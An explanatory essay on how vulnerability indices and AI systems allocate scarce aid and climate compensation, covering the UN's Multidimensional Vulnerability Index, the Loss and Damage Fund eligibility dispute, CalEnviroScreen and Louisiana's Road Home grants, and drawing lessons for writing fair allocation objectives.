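# Specifying fair objectives for AI that allocates aid and compensation: lessons from climate vulnerability indices

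## How vulnerability indices and AI divide aid

A vulnerability index combines several measurements into a single score meant to show how badly shocks such as floods, droughts or storms could harm a place or a group of people. Governments and international bodies use these scores when they don't have enough money to protect or compensate every claimant. Some indices cover only climate, while others add price shocks, epidemics and war. Machine learning software has begun to take over parts of this work, either producing the scores or acting on them.

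Four ideas recur in the climate indices. A hazard is the physical event or trend that does the damage, such as a cyclone or sea level rise. Exposure is the presence of people, homes and crops in the hazard's path. Sensitivity is how much harm they suffer when the hazard reaches them. A mud-brick house and a concrete one on the same street can be equally exposed but differ greatly in sensitivity. Adaptive capacity is the ability to prepare, cope and adjust, which depends on resources such as savings, clinics, roads and a working government.

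### From measurements to a score

The builders of an index start with indicators, each a single measured quantity, such as the share of a district's people who live near sea level. Often they can't directly measure what matters, such as how well sick people get treated, so they use a proxy like the number of clinics per thousand people.

Indicators come in different units, so the next step is to normalise them, or put them on one scale. A common method takes each place's value, subtracts the lowest value of any place, divides by the gap between the lowest and highest values, and multiplies by 100. If the share of people living near sea level ranges from 0% to 40% across a country's districts, a district with 10% scores 25.

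Each indicator then receives a weight, which sets how much it counts. Combining the weighted indicators into one score is called aggregation, and the usual formula is a plain weighted average. For example, if a district has 25 on the sea-level indicator and 80 on poverty, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give it a score of 47. Swapping the weights raises the score to 58.

Many schemes set a threshold score above which a place or person qualifies. With a threshold of 50, this district qualifies under the second set of weights but not the first, though nothing about the district has changed. Other schemes divide the money in proportion to the scores, so a small difference in score no longer decides whether a place or person gets anything, but the weights matter just as much.

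### Where the scores go

The largest sums move between countries. Development banks and funds generally use national income per head to decide which countries can get grants and cheap loans. The United Nations' *Multidimensional Vulnerability Index* calls this a weak measure of well-being, especially for countries at high risk of outside shocks. A country above the income limit can lose access to cheap loans however exposed it is. The UN's response is the index of the same name (MVI), which scores all developing countries on their exposure to outside shocks and their lack of resilience to them. Small island states first proposed the index, and the General Assembly adopted it in August 2024.

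The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Multidimensional Vulnerability Index* (2024), makes use of the MVI voluntary and states that nobody should use it, directly or indirectly, to limit any developing country's access to development cooperation. This condition is hard to meet with a fixed budget, because giving one country more money on the basis of its score leaves less for others. The clause may soon be tested in practice. The United Nations' *Operationalizing the Multi-dimensional Vulnerability Index (MVI)* (2026) reports that pilot exercises include work to build the MVI into the allocation formula of a "vertical" fund, one that pays for a single purpose.

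Within countries, governments use scores to direct grants to neighbourhoods. A California state agency publishes CalEnviroScreen, which ranks the state's census tracts (areas of roughly 4,000 people) by pollution burden and residents' vulnerability. California uses the ranking to direct public money, including some of the revenue from its carbon market.

Cash transfer programmes divide aid at a still smaller scale, among households. Programmes that cannot check incomes often use a proxy means test. This formula predicts how well off a household is from things an official can see or ask about, such as the roof or the number of children, and the programme compares the result with a cutoff.

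Disaster payments are the fourth use. Some are made after a survey of the damage. Others are released automatically by a trigger, a measured event such as rainfall below a set level. The newest international fund in this area is the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, or Loss and Damage Fund. "Loss and damage" is the harm from climate change that neither cutting emissions nor adapting prevents. Governments agreed in 2022 to create the fund to help developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change, according to the UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. As of March 2026, its board had not decided how to divide the money among them.

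### How little there is to divide

Aid has become much scarcer since 2024. OECD (2026) reports that official development assistance, the grants and cheap loans that governments give to poorer countries, fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest fall on record, to $174.3 billion. This was 0.26% of the donors' combined national income, down from 0.34% the year before.

The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), which counts net flows in 2024 prices and so gives slightly different totals, shows aid falling another 6.9% in 2026, to $152 billion, the lowest since 2014. Countries that score as vulnerable on almost any index are expected to lose aid too. The OECD expects direct aid from donor governments to the countries the UN classes as least developed to fall 10.9% in 2026, after a 25.8% fall in 2025. It projects that small island developing states will lose a third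 of their aid between 2024 and 2026. Humanitarian aid is projected to fall by about 40% over the same two years.

Humanitarian appeals also cover fewer people than need help. In its yearly plan for 2027, launched on 7 December 2026, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, asks for $37 billion to help 148 million people in 41 countries, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) reports that about 234 million people need emergency help, so the plan would leave out some 86 million even if fully funded. In 2026, 31 million people with severe needs got no aid.

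Humanitarian Action's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), OCHA's summary of the 2026 plan, counted 239 million people in need. It targeted 135 million of them, at a cost of $33 billion, and prioritized 87 million of those, at a cost of $23 billion.

News agencies disagree about how much of the 2026 appeal donors funded. Al-Monitor's *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026), a Reuters report, gives about 71%. Noovo Info's *L'ONU a besoin de 37 milliards $ US* (2026), an Associated Press report in French, gives 46%, and according to it the appeal grew to $35 billion during the year. Both most likely describe the same money, since 46% of $35 billion is $16.1 billion and 71% of the appeal's $23 billion core is $16.3 billion. The percentage depends on whose needs the denominator includes, so an official could conclude from one report that the year had gone tolerably and from the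 other that it had gone terribly.

Money for climate losses is scarcer still. According to Climate Funds Update, governments initially pledged about $661 million to the Loss and Damage Fund and roughly $144 million over the next two years. It also cites estimates that developing countries could be losing $447 billion to $894 billion a year by 2030. All the pledges together are less than 0.2% of the lower annual estimate. The fund set aside $250 million for its start-up phase, enough for 12 to 50 activities at $5 million to $20 million each.

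### Where AI comes in

Scarcity of this kind makes automation attractive. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) argues that today's budgets leave no manual alternative to setting priorities in software. That seems too strong for choices between regions or crises, since Humanitarian Action describes country operations working through the cuts themselves and making "excruciating decisions" about whom to put first. The argument has more force for choices among millions of households, because no agency can visit them all. AI can enter the process at five points, which differ considerably in how much of the decision they leave to a machine.

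The first is estimating need where data are missing. Surveys of poverty and hunger are slow, expensive and often impossible in a war. The World Food Programme's HungerMap LIVE, a public monitoring site, fills the gaps with models that predict how many people in a region are eating too little, using inputs such as rainfall, food prices and conflict. Although these predictions don't decide anything by themselves, others can use them as an indicator in their own formulas.

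Assessing damage is a similar task with a shorter deadline. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, the charity GiveDirectly used a Google tool that combines signs of storm damage in aerial images with poverty data, and offered cash to people in the areas it identified. The appeal is that a family can have money in days instead of waiting for an inspector.

The next task is ranking claimants, which produces an ordered list of people. Proxy means tests have done this with simple statistics for decades. Newer systems use machine learning, as Togo's Novissi emergency cash programme did with mobile-phone data. Nowak wrote in November 2026 that tests, scores and models like these increasingly encode the decision about who gets help first. European Union law classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits, and requires effective human oversight of it.

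A fourth use goes beyond ranking: the software proposes the set of payments that would do the most good, by some measure, within a budget. AllotNet, still a prototype, is one example. It combines a small model, with 23,550 adjustable numbers, designed to learn how people from many cultures judge who should get scarce aid, and a planner that uses those judgements to allocate a budget. So far Nowak has trained it only on an invented population whose moral views he fixed in advance. The planner did 99.4% as well as one that was given those views, which is good evidence that the method works but no evidence about real claimants.

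Under one of Nowak's design rules, the system may build a queue for human review but may never reject anyone. The rule is sensible and matters beyond the prototype, but a limited budget can undo much of it. If the money runs out two thirds of the way down the queue, the people in the last third get nothing, so the system has in effect rejected them.

Finally, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can be used to read applications. Claims for aid and compensation arrive as forms, letters, photographs and transcripts, which a model can sort or summarise far faster than a caseworker. In the related field of unemployment benefits, Nevada approved a contract with Google in 2024 for a system that reads transcripts of appeals and drafts rulings, which a human official then checks. How well this check works depends on whether the official has time to review the draft closely enough to disagree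 with it.

### Stating the objective

In all of these uses, someone has to tell the software what to aim for, or what to predict for people pursuing their own aim. An allocation objective is the full statement of what an allocating system should achieve. It has four parts: whose claims count, what counts as a claim, how claims trade off against each other, and which limits hold regardless of the trade-offs.

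Writing down a fair objective is difficult. AI researchers call this the specification problem. A system that optimises a stated objective will also carry out any mistakes in it. For example, an official might reasonably tell a planner to reach as many people as possible with the money available. OCHA puts the average cost in the 2027 appeal at $250 a person. The largest single appeal, for the occupied Palestinian territory, asks for $4.6 billion to help about three million people, or about $1,500 each. The planner would therefore put Palestinians well down the list, because maximising the number of people reached per dollar means neglecting those who are expensive to reach, even though nobody wrote that into the objective. Nowak names this as one of two dangers, a cold logic under which the most vulnerable are "not cost-effective". The other is people's habit of favouring their own group,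 with or without a machine.

Committees make bad rules too. One difference is that a caseworker who sees a rule produce an absurd result can hesitate, ask a colleague, or quietly bend it, while software applies the rule to every case on the same day. An optimiser is worse than a fixed formula in one respect, because it searches for the highest-scoring plan, and a flaw in the objective can make a high score easy to reach. A slightly wrong weight in a ranking mostly affects claimants near the threshold, but an optimiser that is free to move the whole budget may spend it on whatever the error overvalues.

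A surveyor can test a model's prediction that a household is poor by visiting it, but no visit can settle whether a poor household inland should get aid before a flooded one on the coast. Nowak makes this point about models trained on human choices, writing that without known correct answers to check against, "any model output is a hypothesis".

A vulnerability index is also a statement of this kind, even when its builders regard it as a neutral measurement. Once money is allocated by score, the choice of indicators determines what counts as a claim, the weights determine how claims trade off, and the threshold determines who is excluded. Diplomats, statisticians and residents have spent years disputing indices and finding out what they leave out, usually because somebody lost money as a result. Anyone who has to write an objective for an AI system can learn from these disputes.

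In an invented country with three districts, the government has one fund and wants to give it to the most vulnerable district. Coast is low-lying and floods often, but its people are fairly well off and its clinics and schools are good. Upland seldom floods, but it is very poor and has the worst services in the country. Delta has moderate flooding, moderate poverty and mediocre services. A rule based only on flooding picks Coast, and one based only on poverty picks Upland. Neither rule picks Delta, although its people live with a fair amount of both flooding and poverty.

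## Deciding what the money is for

This government hasn't decided what its fund is for, so better data would not help it choose a district. "Most vulnerable" might mean the people who are worst off today, those whom the next storm would hurt most, or those whom past storms have already hurt. The government might also owe something to people it has harmed itself, or want each dollar to do as much good as possible. These are different reasons for giving money, and they don't all favour the same district.

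### Five grounds for a claim

If the money is for present need, Upland comes first, with scores of 85 for poverty and 75 for weak services. People who are hungry or ill now have an urgent claim, and officials can confirm it with a survey. But flooding no longer affects the ranking. Upland would still come first if the climate were stable, so a climate fund run this way is an ordinary anti-poverty fund. A Coast family that lost its house in a flood yesterday would wait behind people who have not been flooded.

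Future risk can mean the risk of a flood or the risk of serious harm. Coast has the highest risk of a flood, with an exposure score of 95. The risk of serious harm also depends on people's ability to cope. A crude way to include this is to multiply exposure by the weakness of services, which gives 3,025 for Delta, 2,375 for Coast and 1,500 for Upland, so Delta comes first. Paying for risk lets a government build a sea wall before a flood, but it also spends money on harm that may never happen while people with actual losses go without.

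To rank the districts by loss already suffered, the government needs records of past losses. Suppose that over the past ten years floods destroyed $200 million of property in Coast, $120 million in Delta and $10 million in Upland. Coast ranks first, but partly because its people owned more. A family whose $300,000 house washes away has lost ten times as much as a family that loses a $30,000 house, and may still be richer afterwards.

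The fourth ground is the payer's responsibility. Suppose the government once built a dam that trapped the silt that used to replenish Delta's low-lying land, and the land has been sinking ever since. Delta comes first, because the government owes its people compensation for the harm it caused, whereas it owes the others only help. The drawback is that two families flooded to the same depth can have quite different claims, depending on what caused the flood.

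Rich governments have resisted this basis for payment in the climate talks. The Lowy Institute's *A climate loss and damage fund that works*, a policy brief from an Australian think tank, recounts that they explicitly excluded liability and compensation when they recognised loss and damage in Paris in 2015. Contributions to the Loss and Damage Fund are voluntary. But Pacific island negotiators still make the argument. In PINA's *COP31 Negotiations Update* (2026), from a Pacific news service, they cite an International Court of Justice advisory opinion that states have legal obligations on climate change.

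The last ground is how much good the money would do. Upland probably comes first again, since the same cash grant is worth more to a poorer household and a district's first clinic saves more lives than its fifth. Delta could overtake it if Upland's villages are so scattered that aid costs three times as much to deliver. Allocating on this ground neglects people who are expensive to reach, and it also handles debts badly. If the government's dam sank a Delta farmer's field, the farmer's claim doesn't shrink because the money would do more good in Upland, just as a court awarding damages doesn't consider whether somebody else could make better use of them.

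Funds tend to mix these grounds without ranking them. According to Climate Funds Update, the Loss and Damage Fund's founding rules require its board to consider the needs of vulnerable communities, the scale of a disaster relative to a country's circumstances, and the country's capacity to respond. It must also guarantee a minimum for some countries without concentrating too much money on any of them.

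### Who is "particularly vulnerable"?

The longest-running fight over the purpose of climate money is about which countries count as "particularly vulnerable" to climate change. In the 1992 UN climate convention, richer countries promised to help developing countries that fit this description pay for adaptation. The convention describes them mostly by geography: small islands, low coasts, dry land, areas liable to floods or drought, and fragile mountains. It also mentions landlocked countries and economies that depend on fossil fuels. Climate Home News' *Which countries are ‘particularly vulnerable’ to climate change?* calls the definition broad enough to include every nation in the world.

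Negotiators later narrowed the category of particularly vulnerable countries by naming groups. In Bali in 2007 they called for attention to particularly vulnerable developing countries, "especially" the least developed countries and small island states, and also to African countries affected by drought, desertification and floods. *Defining climate vulnerability in the context of Loss & Damage* (Anisimov and Vallejo, 2023) counts 91 countries under this wording if every African country qualifies. It counts 80 under a very strict reading of the 1992 text, while eligibility for development aid would give 143. The G77, the main bloc of developing countries, has 134 members.

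At COP27, the 2022 climate conference in Egypt that created the fund, governments again left out the groups and kept only the two disputed words, which each side could interpret in its own way. The European Union wanted the money to go to a limited set of countries, and its climate chief at the time, Frans Timmermans, said China should pay in. The G77 wanted every developing country to be eligible, and its lead negotiator on the issue, Vicente Yu, wrote afterwards that "all developing countries are particularly vulnerable".

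The small island states had asked for protection for the vulnerable, "especially the particularly vulnerable such as Sids and LDCs", meaning themselves and the least developed countries. This was close to the EU's language. Madeleine Diouf of Senegal, speaking for the least developed countries, also preferred a narrower reading, based on a country's existing capacity to cope. So the poorest countries and the islands had some interest in a short list, even though they negotiate alongside the middle-income countries that it would drop.

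Floods in Pakistan in 2022 affected 33 million people and displaced eight million. But Pakistan is a lower-middle-income country and belongs to none of the named groups, while the small island group includes Singapore and Bahrain. Timmermans said that in his view Pakistan did count as particularly vulnerable. Counting it would resolve that one case without changing the rule, which also excludes Peru, Ecuador and Colombia, as Anisimov and Vallejo point out.

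Much of this is due to the size of the fund. On the fund's board, members from developed countries wanted to set aside a substantial share for islands and the least developed countries because the fund had so little money. According to Climate Funds Update, many members from developing countries saw this as an attempt to keep the fund small. Their concern was reasonable, because a small fund looks adequate when few countries can claim from it. Under a compromise for the start-up phase, all particularly vulnerable developing countries may apply, but at least half the money is reserved for islands and the least developed countries. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, reports that the fund had received $422 million in cash by April 2026, out of $822 million pledged and contributed.

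Nobody had settled the definition by the time COP31 met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. A month earlier the fund had faced its first emergency, after floods in Nepal. Its board set aside about $20 million, the first time it had earmarked money for any country, according to Jamaica Observer's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million aid for Nepal* (2026). *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), from the campaign group Fill The Fund, puts Nepal's recovery needs at $4.71 billion, so the grant would cover about 0.4% of them. Nepal is mountainous and was on the UN's list of least developed countries, so it qualified under any reading of the definition and the board didn't have to choose one.

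COP31 didn't settle the question either, though governments could have used the meeting to give the fund guidance on eligibility. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the EU, Canada, the UK and New Zealand held that no guidance was appropriate, with New Zealand calling it "premature" before the fund had approved its first requests. Developing countries pushed for guidance, mostly on getting money out faster. The adopted text encourages the board to learn from the start-up phase when it designs its long-term model. The conference's wider "pact" collapsed in the final hours, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes the outcome on support after climate disasters as fairly limited or procedural. The board plans to work on long-term allocation rules well into 2027.

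### Can science settle the list?

Richard Klein, a researcher at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), argued long before the fund existed that the whole question can't be left to experts. Klein (2009), in *Identifying Countries that are Particularly Vulnerable*, notes that the 1992 convention creates a duty towards particularly vulnerable countries, yet governments have never agreed on a way to measure vulnerability. Any method has to compare different kinds of damage, such as deaths, wrecked infrastructure and vanished species, so somebody has to judge which outcomes are worse. Experts have no special authority over that judgement, so they can't supply an objectively true list. Klein (2010), in *Which Countries are Particularly Vulnerable?*, adds that the political decisions inside an index change the ranking of countries and therefore who gets the money.

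In 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, drafted a world map of vulnerability for a report summary that governments have to approve. According to Climate Home News, the map left out exposure to storms, floods and sea level rise because there was no consensus on how to compare the severity of different hazards. Some governments complained that national averages hide differences within countries. Others thought that the criteria on governance and corruption favoured wealthy nations. The final summary did not include the map, though a similar one appeared in the full report.

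Still, much of the question is factual. Hydrologists can estimate how many people live below a given flood line, and epidemiologists can estimate how many of them a flood would kill. Once somebody has stated a criterion, anyone can check whether a country meets it. Facts can also settle a ranking when one place is worse on everything that counts. A fourth district scoring 97 on exposure, 90 on poverty and 80 on weak services would rank ahead of Coast, Delta and Upland however the government weighted the three measures.

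A smaller set of important questions remains after all the facts are in. The 2022 floods hit about one in seven Pakistanis, while the rising sea threatens everyone in Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of only about 10,000 people. Measurement can't show whether the number of people affected or their share of the population should count for more. It also can't show how to compare a country in trouble now with one that will be in worse trouble in 2070, or how vulnerable a country must be to count as "particularly" vulnerable.

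Klein also made a stronger claim in a 2022 interview quoted by SEI: "Indices can tell you whatever you want them to tell you." That goes too far. The University of Notre Dame's index ranks Niger as the most vulnerable country and Switzerland as the least, and it's hard to imagine a serious index that swaps them. The evidence rules out many rankings but leaves room for dispute about countries between the extremes, where indices differ in their definitions, data and ways of combining indicators, as Bekaert, Fonton and colleagues (2025) note.

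Klein's argument leaves experts with plenty to do, provided someone with the authority to make the value judgements has first made them and written them down. People who dislike the resulting list can then see which judgement to dispute. If the judgements are hidden in a formula, or in a model that learned them from past allocations, critics can only object to the result.

Anisimov and Vallejo suggest classifying losses by whether adaptation could have prevented them, instead of comparing countries. Some losses, such as an island's disappearance, lie beyond a "hard" limit, which no amount of adaptation can overcome. Others lie beyond a "soft" limit, which more money or better planning could overcome. This approach suits a fund for loss and damage better than a general measure of vulnerability does, because it ties payment to the harm the fund exists to address. But Anisimov and Vallejo acknowledge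 that soft limits bring back the problem of comparison, because what a place could have prevented depends on its capacity, which is hard to compare across very different contexts.

### States or communities

All these lists name countries, but climate damage happens to people. Climate Home News observes that an elderly homeless person in Switzerland will find a heatwave harder to handle than the president of Niger. In allAfrica's *Who Qualifies for Loss and Damage Funding?* (2026), legal scholar Sakshi and human geographer Guy Jackson conclude that country labels are the wrong unit. If a definition names only some states, a community facing irreversible harm in an unnamed state gets nothing. They want the money to reach the people who need it most in all developing countries, and communities to have direct access to the fund.

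The argument has some appeal to both sides of the older dispute. The G77 can use it to argue that every developing country should be eligible because each contains particularly vulnerable people. The EU's chief negotiator, Jacob Werksman, spoke after COP27 of reaching vulnerable communities in middle-income countries, which would help some people in a country like Pakistan without giving its government an open-ended claim.

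The problem is that only states sign treaties. The fund's founding rules promise small grants for communities and Indigenous peoples, and in 2024 hundreds of civil society groups asked for a dedicated route for communities. But according to Climate Funds Update, the start-up phase has no such route, and every request must come from a national authority or have its endorsement. A community that is vulnerable because its government neglects it must therefore ask that government to apply on its behalf or endorse its request.

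Direct access would remove this obstacle, but the fund would then have to compare many thousands of communities instead of 80 or 143 countries, usually with much thinner data. Someone would also have to decide where one community ends and the next begins. Even with smaller claimants, the fund would still have to decide what their claims are based on. Choosing between a poor village with no floods and a flooded village with some savings raises the same question as choosing between Upland and Coast.

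### Scoring emissions and income too

The Lowy Institute's proposal keeps states as the claimants and adds more grounds for a claim. It starts from the fact that the official category of developing countries dates from 1992. China, Indonesia and Brazil are eligible for the fund although they are among the world's ten largest emitters. The proposal would reserve at least 60% to 70% of the money for small island states and the least developed countries, and score applicants on several criteria.

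The Lowy Institute's *Multi-factor criteria to determine equitable disbursement of funds*, a table that accompanies the brief, gives a high weight to emissions over the previous five years, with higher emissions weakening a country's claim. Higher GDP over the same period also weakens the claim and has a high weight, split equally between GDP per person and total GDP. Efforts to build resilience, judged relative to a country's capacity, get a medium weight. Vulnerability, measured with an existing index, gets a low to medium weight.

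The table is useful because it gives the principle behind each criterion, such as fairness, capacity or responsibility, so critics can see what to object to, and there are many grounds for objection. Suppose two countries have the same income per person, emissions per person and flood risk, but one has a million people and the other a hundred million. The larger country has a hundred times the total emissions and GDP, so it does worse on both of the heavily weighted criteria, though its people are no richer and no more to blame. A rule meant to stop China from collecting money would therefore also count against Pakistan and Nigeria.

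Responsibility also works differently here than in Delta, where the government's dam gave the victims a claim against the government. In the Lowy table, a country's emissions weaken the claims of its own flood victims, most of whom emitted very little. The criterion on resilience efforts similarly gives governments a reason to prepare, but takes money from people whose government didn't. Scoring emissions per person would fix the first problem but not the second, which comes from judging flood victims by their state's record.

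### Compensation after Hurricane Katrina

Loss seems the easiest of the five grounds to turn into a formula, since officials can inspect a ruined house and estimate the cost of the damage. Louisiana tried this after hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. Its federally funded Road Home programme gave roughly $9 billion to about 130,000 homeowners. The rebuilding grant started from the lower of the repair cost and the house's market value before the storm. Officials then subtracted insurance payouts and other aid, and capped the grant at $150,000.

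Suppose two houses of the same size each need $130,000 of repairs, and each owner received $30,000 from insurance. The first house was worth $180,000 before the storm, so its grant is the repair cost minus the insurance payment, or $100,000, which is enough to rebuild. The second stood in a neighbourhood with lower prices and was worth $90,000. Its grant is that value minus the insurance payment, or $60,000, which leaves the owner $40,000 short for the same repairs.

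In New Orleans, after decades of segregation and discriminatory lending, lower-priced neighbourhoods were disproportionately Black. The formula did not mention race, yet Black homeowners were more likely than white ones to have their grants limited by their homes' pre-storm value. In 2008 two fair housing organisations and a group of Black homeowners sued the federal housing department and the state agency in charge. In 2010 a federal judge ordered the state to stop using pre-storm values for new grants, but an appeals court reversed the order the following year.

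The two sides settled in July 2011. The state agreed to offer another $62 million to owners in four badly damaged parishes whose grants had been calculated from pre-storm value. During the case, the state had already lifted a cap on supplementary grants for owners with low and moderate incomes, which sent about $470 million to some 13,000 households. Even so, a 2022 investigation by ProPublica and two New Orleans newsrooms found that people in the city's poorest areas had to cover about 30% of their rebuilding costs after all aid and insurance, compared with about 20% in the most affluent areas.

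The programme's purpose, as its name suggests, was to get people home, which requires enough money to rebuild. But Louisiana based its formula partly on lost wealth, so people whose houses the market had undervalued got less than they needed. Checking that the formula ignored race would not have revealed this problem. The formula would be easier to defend if the purpose were to compensate owners for lost wealth, because paying more than $90,000 for the loss of a $90,000 asset leaves the owner better off than before the storm.

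Renters did even worse under this part of the programme because they could not claim a homeowner's grant. The state's money for rental housing went to landlords.

### Losses without a price

The lower figure in the Road Home formula was a price, but much of what climate change destroys has no price. Non-economic loss is harm to things that people don't buy and sell, such as lives, health, burial grounds, languages, or a country's territory lost to the sea. According to the UNFCCC, the 2022 decision to create the Loss and Damage Fund explicitly covers such losses. The Lowy Institute calls it the only multilateral fund with a mandate to address them.

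An objective that counts money treats these losses as zero unless someone assigns them a monetary value. Suppose that over the past decade floods killed only 10 people in Coast, because it has good warnings and hospitals, but killed 60 in Delta and washed away the district's oldest cemetery. Coast still ranks first by $80 million if the objective counts property damage, but Delta ranks first if it counts deaths.

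Measuring losses relative to income helps only with property. For sudden disasters, the Lowy Institute proposes paying according to the share of GDP lost, up to a cap, much as an EU disaster fund does with national income. This stops rich places from collecting more simply because they own more, but it leaves out losses that GDP doesn't measure, such as the loss of a cemetery.

Economists have tried to solve this problem by putting a price on every kind of loss. In the mid-1990s, economists writing for the IPCC used estimates based on what people can pay for safety, which made a death in a poor country worth a small fraction of a death in a rich one. India's government was among those that objected. A planner using such prices would protect rich people first. Using one value for every life removes that bias, but someone still has to choose the value and decide separately what other losses,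 such as a cemetery, are worth.

Some harms are hard to record. The Lowy Institute describes communities in Bangladesh that report more skin disease and pigmentation as their water turns salty and temperatures rise. Where people prize lighter skin, families respond by keeping girls indoors and marrying them off younger. Medical bills would reflect almost none of this harm, and they would not show what a girl lost by leaving school.

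A fund can pay for such losses without pricing them. It can count deaths or destroyed sacred sites in their own units and consider them alongside financial losses when it assesses a claim. It can pay to move artefacts, or for mourning ceremonies and long-term counselling, as the Lowy Institute suggests. It can also ask the people affected what would help. According to the brief, some have named better health care or help with mortgage payments. These remedies have ordinary costs, so the fund can price them instead of the loss. When money runs short, the fund still has to choose between claimants, and it can't do that by adding up the costs of remedies, since the people who lost most may ask for the least.

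## Choosing whom to compare and what to measure

Suppose the government of Coast, Delta and Upland decides that the fund is for people who are poor now. Before it can pay anyone, it still has to choose what to compare, such as districts or households, and what to measure in each one. These choices affect who gets the money, even though they look like statistical questions.

### Countries, districts or households

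Suppose a country has three districts, Coast with 6 million people, Delta with 3 million and Upland with 1 million, and the poverty score is the percentage of residents who are poor. The national rate is 43%, and Upland's is 85%. In the country next door, half the people in every district are poor. A donor that compares national rates sends its money next door, although no district there is as poor as Upland. The national figure is accurate, but Upland has little effect on it because it has only a tenth of the population.

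Comparing districts reveals Upland's poverty but creates another problem. Upland is the poorest district, yet it has the fewest poor people, with 850,000 compared with 1.65 million in Delta and 1.8 million in Coast. A fund that paid everyone in Upland and nobody else would miss 80% of the country's poor and pay 150,000 people who aren't poor. Comparing households would avoid both errors in theory, but officials would need information about roughly two million households, and the formulas they use in place of visits produce errors of their own.

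An area's average can also change because different people have moved in. California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) met this problem when it updated its CalEnviroScreen index in 2026. OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* discusses a census tract at Hunters Point in San Francisco, where a former naval shipyard left radioactive material and toxic chemicals. The tract's score fell steeply between version 4.0 and the draft of version 5.0. Its population had doubled within the same boundary, and OEHHA thinks wealthier people probably moved into new housing there. The agency accepts that longer-term residents may have seen no improvement in their surroundings. Those residents could lose priority for public money because wealthier people moved into the tract.

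Redrawn boundaries have a similar effect. Across California, 183 tracts moved by more than 30 percentile points between the two versions, and 38 of them had ranked above the 75th percentile in the earlier one. OEHHA attributes most of the falls among those 38 to new census boundaries, which often split a large tract into several small ones. Smaller tracts show more local detail, but their data are noisier. Some commenters complained that the survey estimates behind the unemployment figures vary too much to be reliable for small tracts.

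### Shares and totals

Whatever the unit of comparison, somebody has to decide whether to measure harm by the number of people affected or as a percentage of the population or economy. Counting people puts Pakistan's floods far ahead of sea-level rise in Tuvalu, and using percentages reverses the order. Small states often lead rankings by percentage because one storm can cover their whole territory and do damage worth more than their GDP, which no storm could do to India. Hurricane Maria did damage worth 226% of Dominica's GDP in 2017, according to Beynon (2025) in *Climate Finance Allocations and Vulnerability*, a comparison of vulnerability indices for the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

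Losses as a share of the country matter because a country that has lost nearly everything has no undamaged region to tax or to send rescuers from. Total losses also matter, since a flood victim in a large country counts as much as one on an island. Small island states make up 26% of the 140 developing countries that Beynon compares, but have 1% of the people. On one index's measure of exposure, they make up 64% of the most exposed tenth of countries, but have 0.1% of the people in those countries.

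A fund could use the share to judge whether a country can cope alone and the total to judge how much help it needs. Even then, some islands would get too little, because protecting a small place can cost a lot per person. The World Bank, which Beynon cites, puts the cost of adapting Tuvalu to half a metre of sea level rise at about $1 billion, or roughly $100,000 per resident.

### What the UN's index measures

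The MVI compares countries. A panel of 12 experts designed it under two co-chairs, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda and a former prime minister of Norway. Their report, United Nations (2023), divides the index into two pillars. Structural vulnerability is the risk that recurrent external shocks and stresses will hold back a country's development. Lack of structural resilience is weakness in a country's inherited capacity to withstand those shocks and recover. The panel chose 26 indicators, 13 for each pillar, and many of them are shares or rates.

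| | Structural vulnerability | Lack of structural resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Reliance on a few exports; unstable export revenue; dependence on imported food and fuel | Distance from world markets; small population; low investment; production concentrated in few sectors |
| Environmental | Victims of natural hazards; damage from natural hazards; rainfall shocks; temperature shocks; low-lying coast; drylands | Little fresh water; little cropland; few trees |
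| Social | Victims of epidemics; conflict deaths in the region; homicides in the region; refugees from abroad | Many dependants per worker; crowding; poor sanitation; child deaths; few years of schooling; few women in parliament |

The UN Secretary-General had set five principles for choosing indicators. The index should cover economic, environmental and social matters (multidimensionality), suit all developing countries (universality), count only factors outside a government's control (exogeneity), use reliable and comparable data (availability), and have a design that people can understand (readability). The panel added a working rule that excluded any indicator with data missing for more than 10% of countries.

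The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS, 2023) called these principles "often-competing". For example, universality led the panel to reject measures of fish stocks and ocean damage, because too many marine indicators would favour coastal states. But the panel included other indicators that hardly apply to islands. Seychelles News Agency's *AOSIS Leaders Meeting* quotes the president of Seychelles objecting that regional conflict and refugees would matter only to some countries. A universal index has to include indicators that are irrelevant to many of the countries it scores, and a zero on an irrelevant indicator makes a country look less vulnerable. The panel's formula reduces this effect by giving extra influence to high scores.

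### What governments asked for

The panel presented a prototype to governments, development banks and research institutes between April and June 2023. The Asian Development Bank sent a statement on the method. The United Nations' *Summary of Panel Decisions Following Consultations with Member States* gives the panel's answers to requests but doesn't name who made each one.

The panel agreed to drop trade openness because evidence that it makes countries more vulnerable was inconsistent. It kept population density, which at least one commenter had apparently wanted removed. Most requests were for additions, and the panel refused nearly all of them. It rejected a few because other indicators already covered them; malaria, for example, is part of the epidemics indicator. It rejected state capacity and the liberalisation of capital flows because it considered them matters of policy, and energy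 and communications infrastructure because there was too little data.

Poverty was a more serious omission. Nepal, speaking for the least developed countries, called it "a root cause and fundamental determinant of vulnerability" and asked how the index took it into account (LDC Group, *Remarks by the LDCs Chair Nepal on MVI Briefing*, 2023). The panel left poverty out because it is closely correlated with national income, and the MVI was supposed to supplement income figures rather than repeat them.

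This is sensible if a fund uses both measures, but the results look odd if it uses the MVI alone. In the panel's 2023 scores, Singapore and Bangladesh tie at 52.4, and Kuwait's 64.0 is far above Mozambique's 47.5. The index counts Singapore's very high population density and scarce cropland and fresh water as a lack of resilience, although Singapore can afford to import food and purify seawater. Among the three districts, an index that ignored poverty would leave out most of the reason to help Upland.

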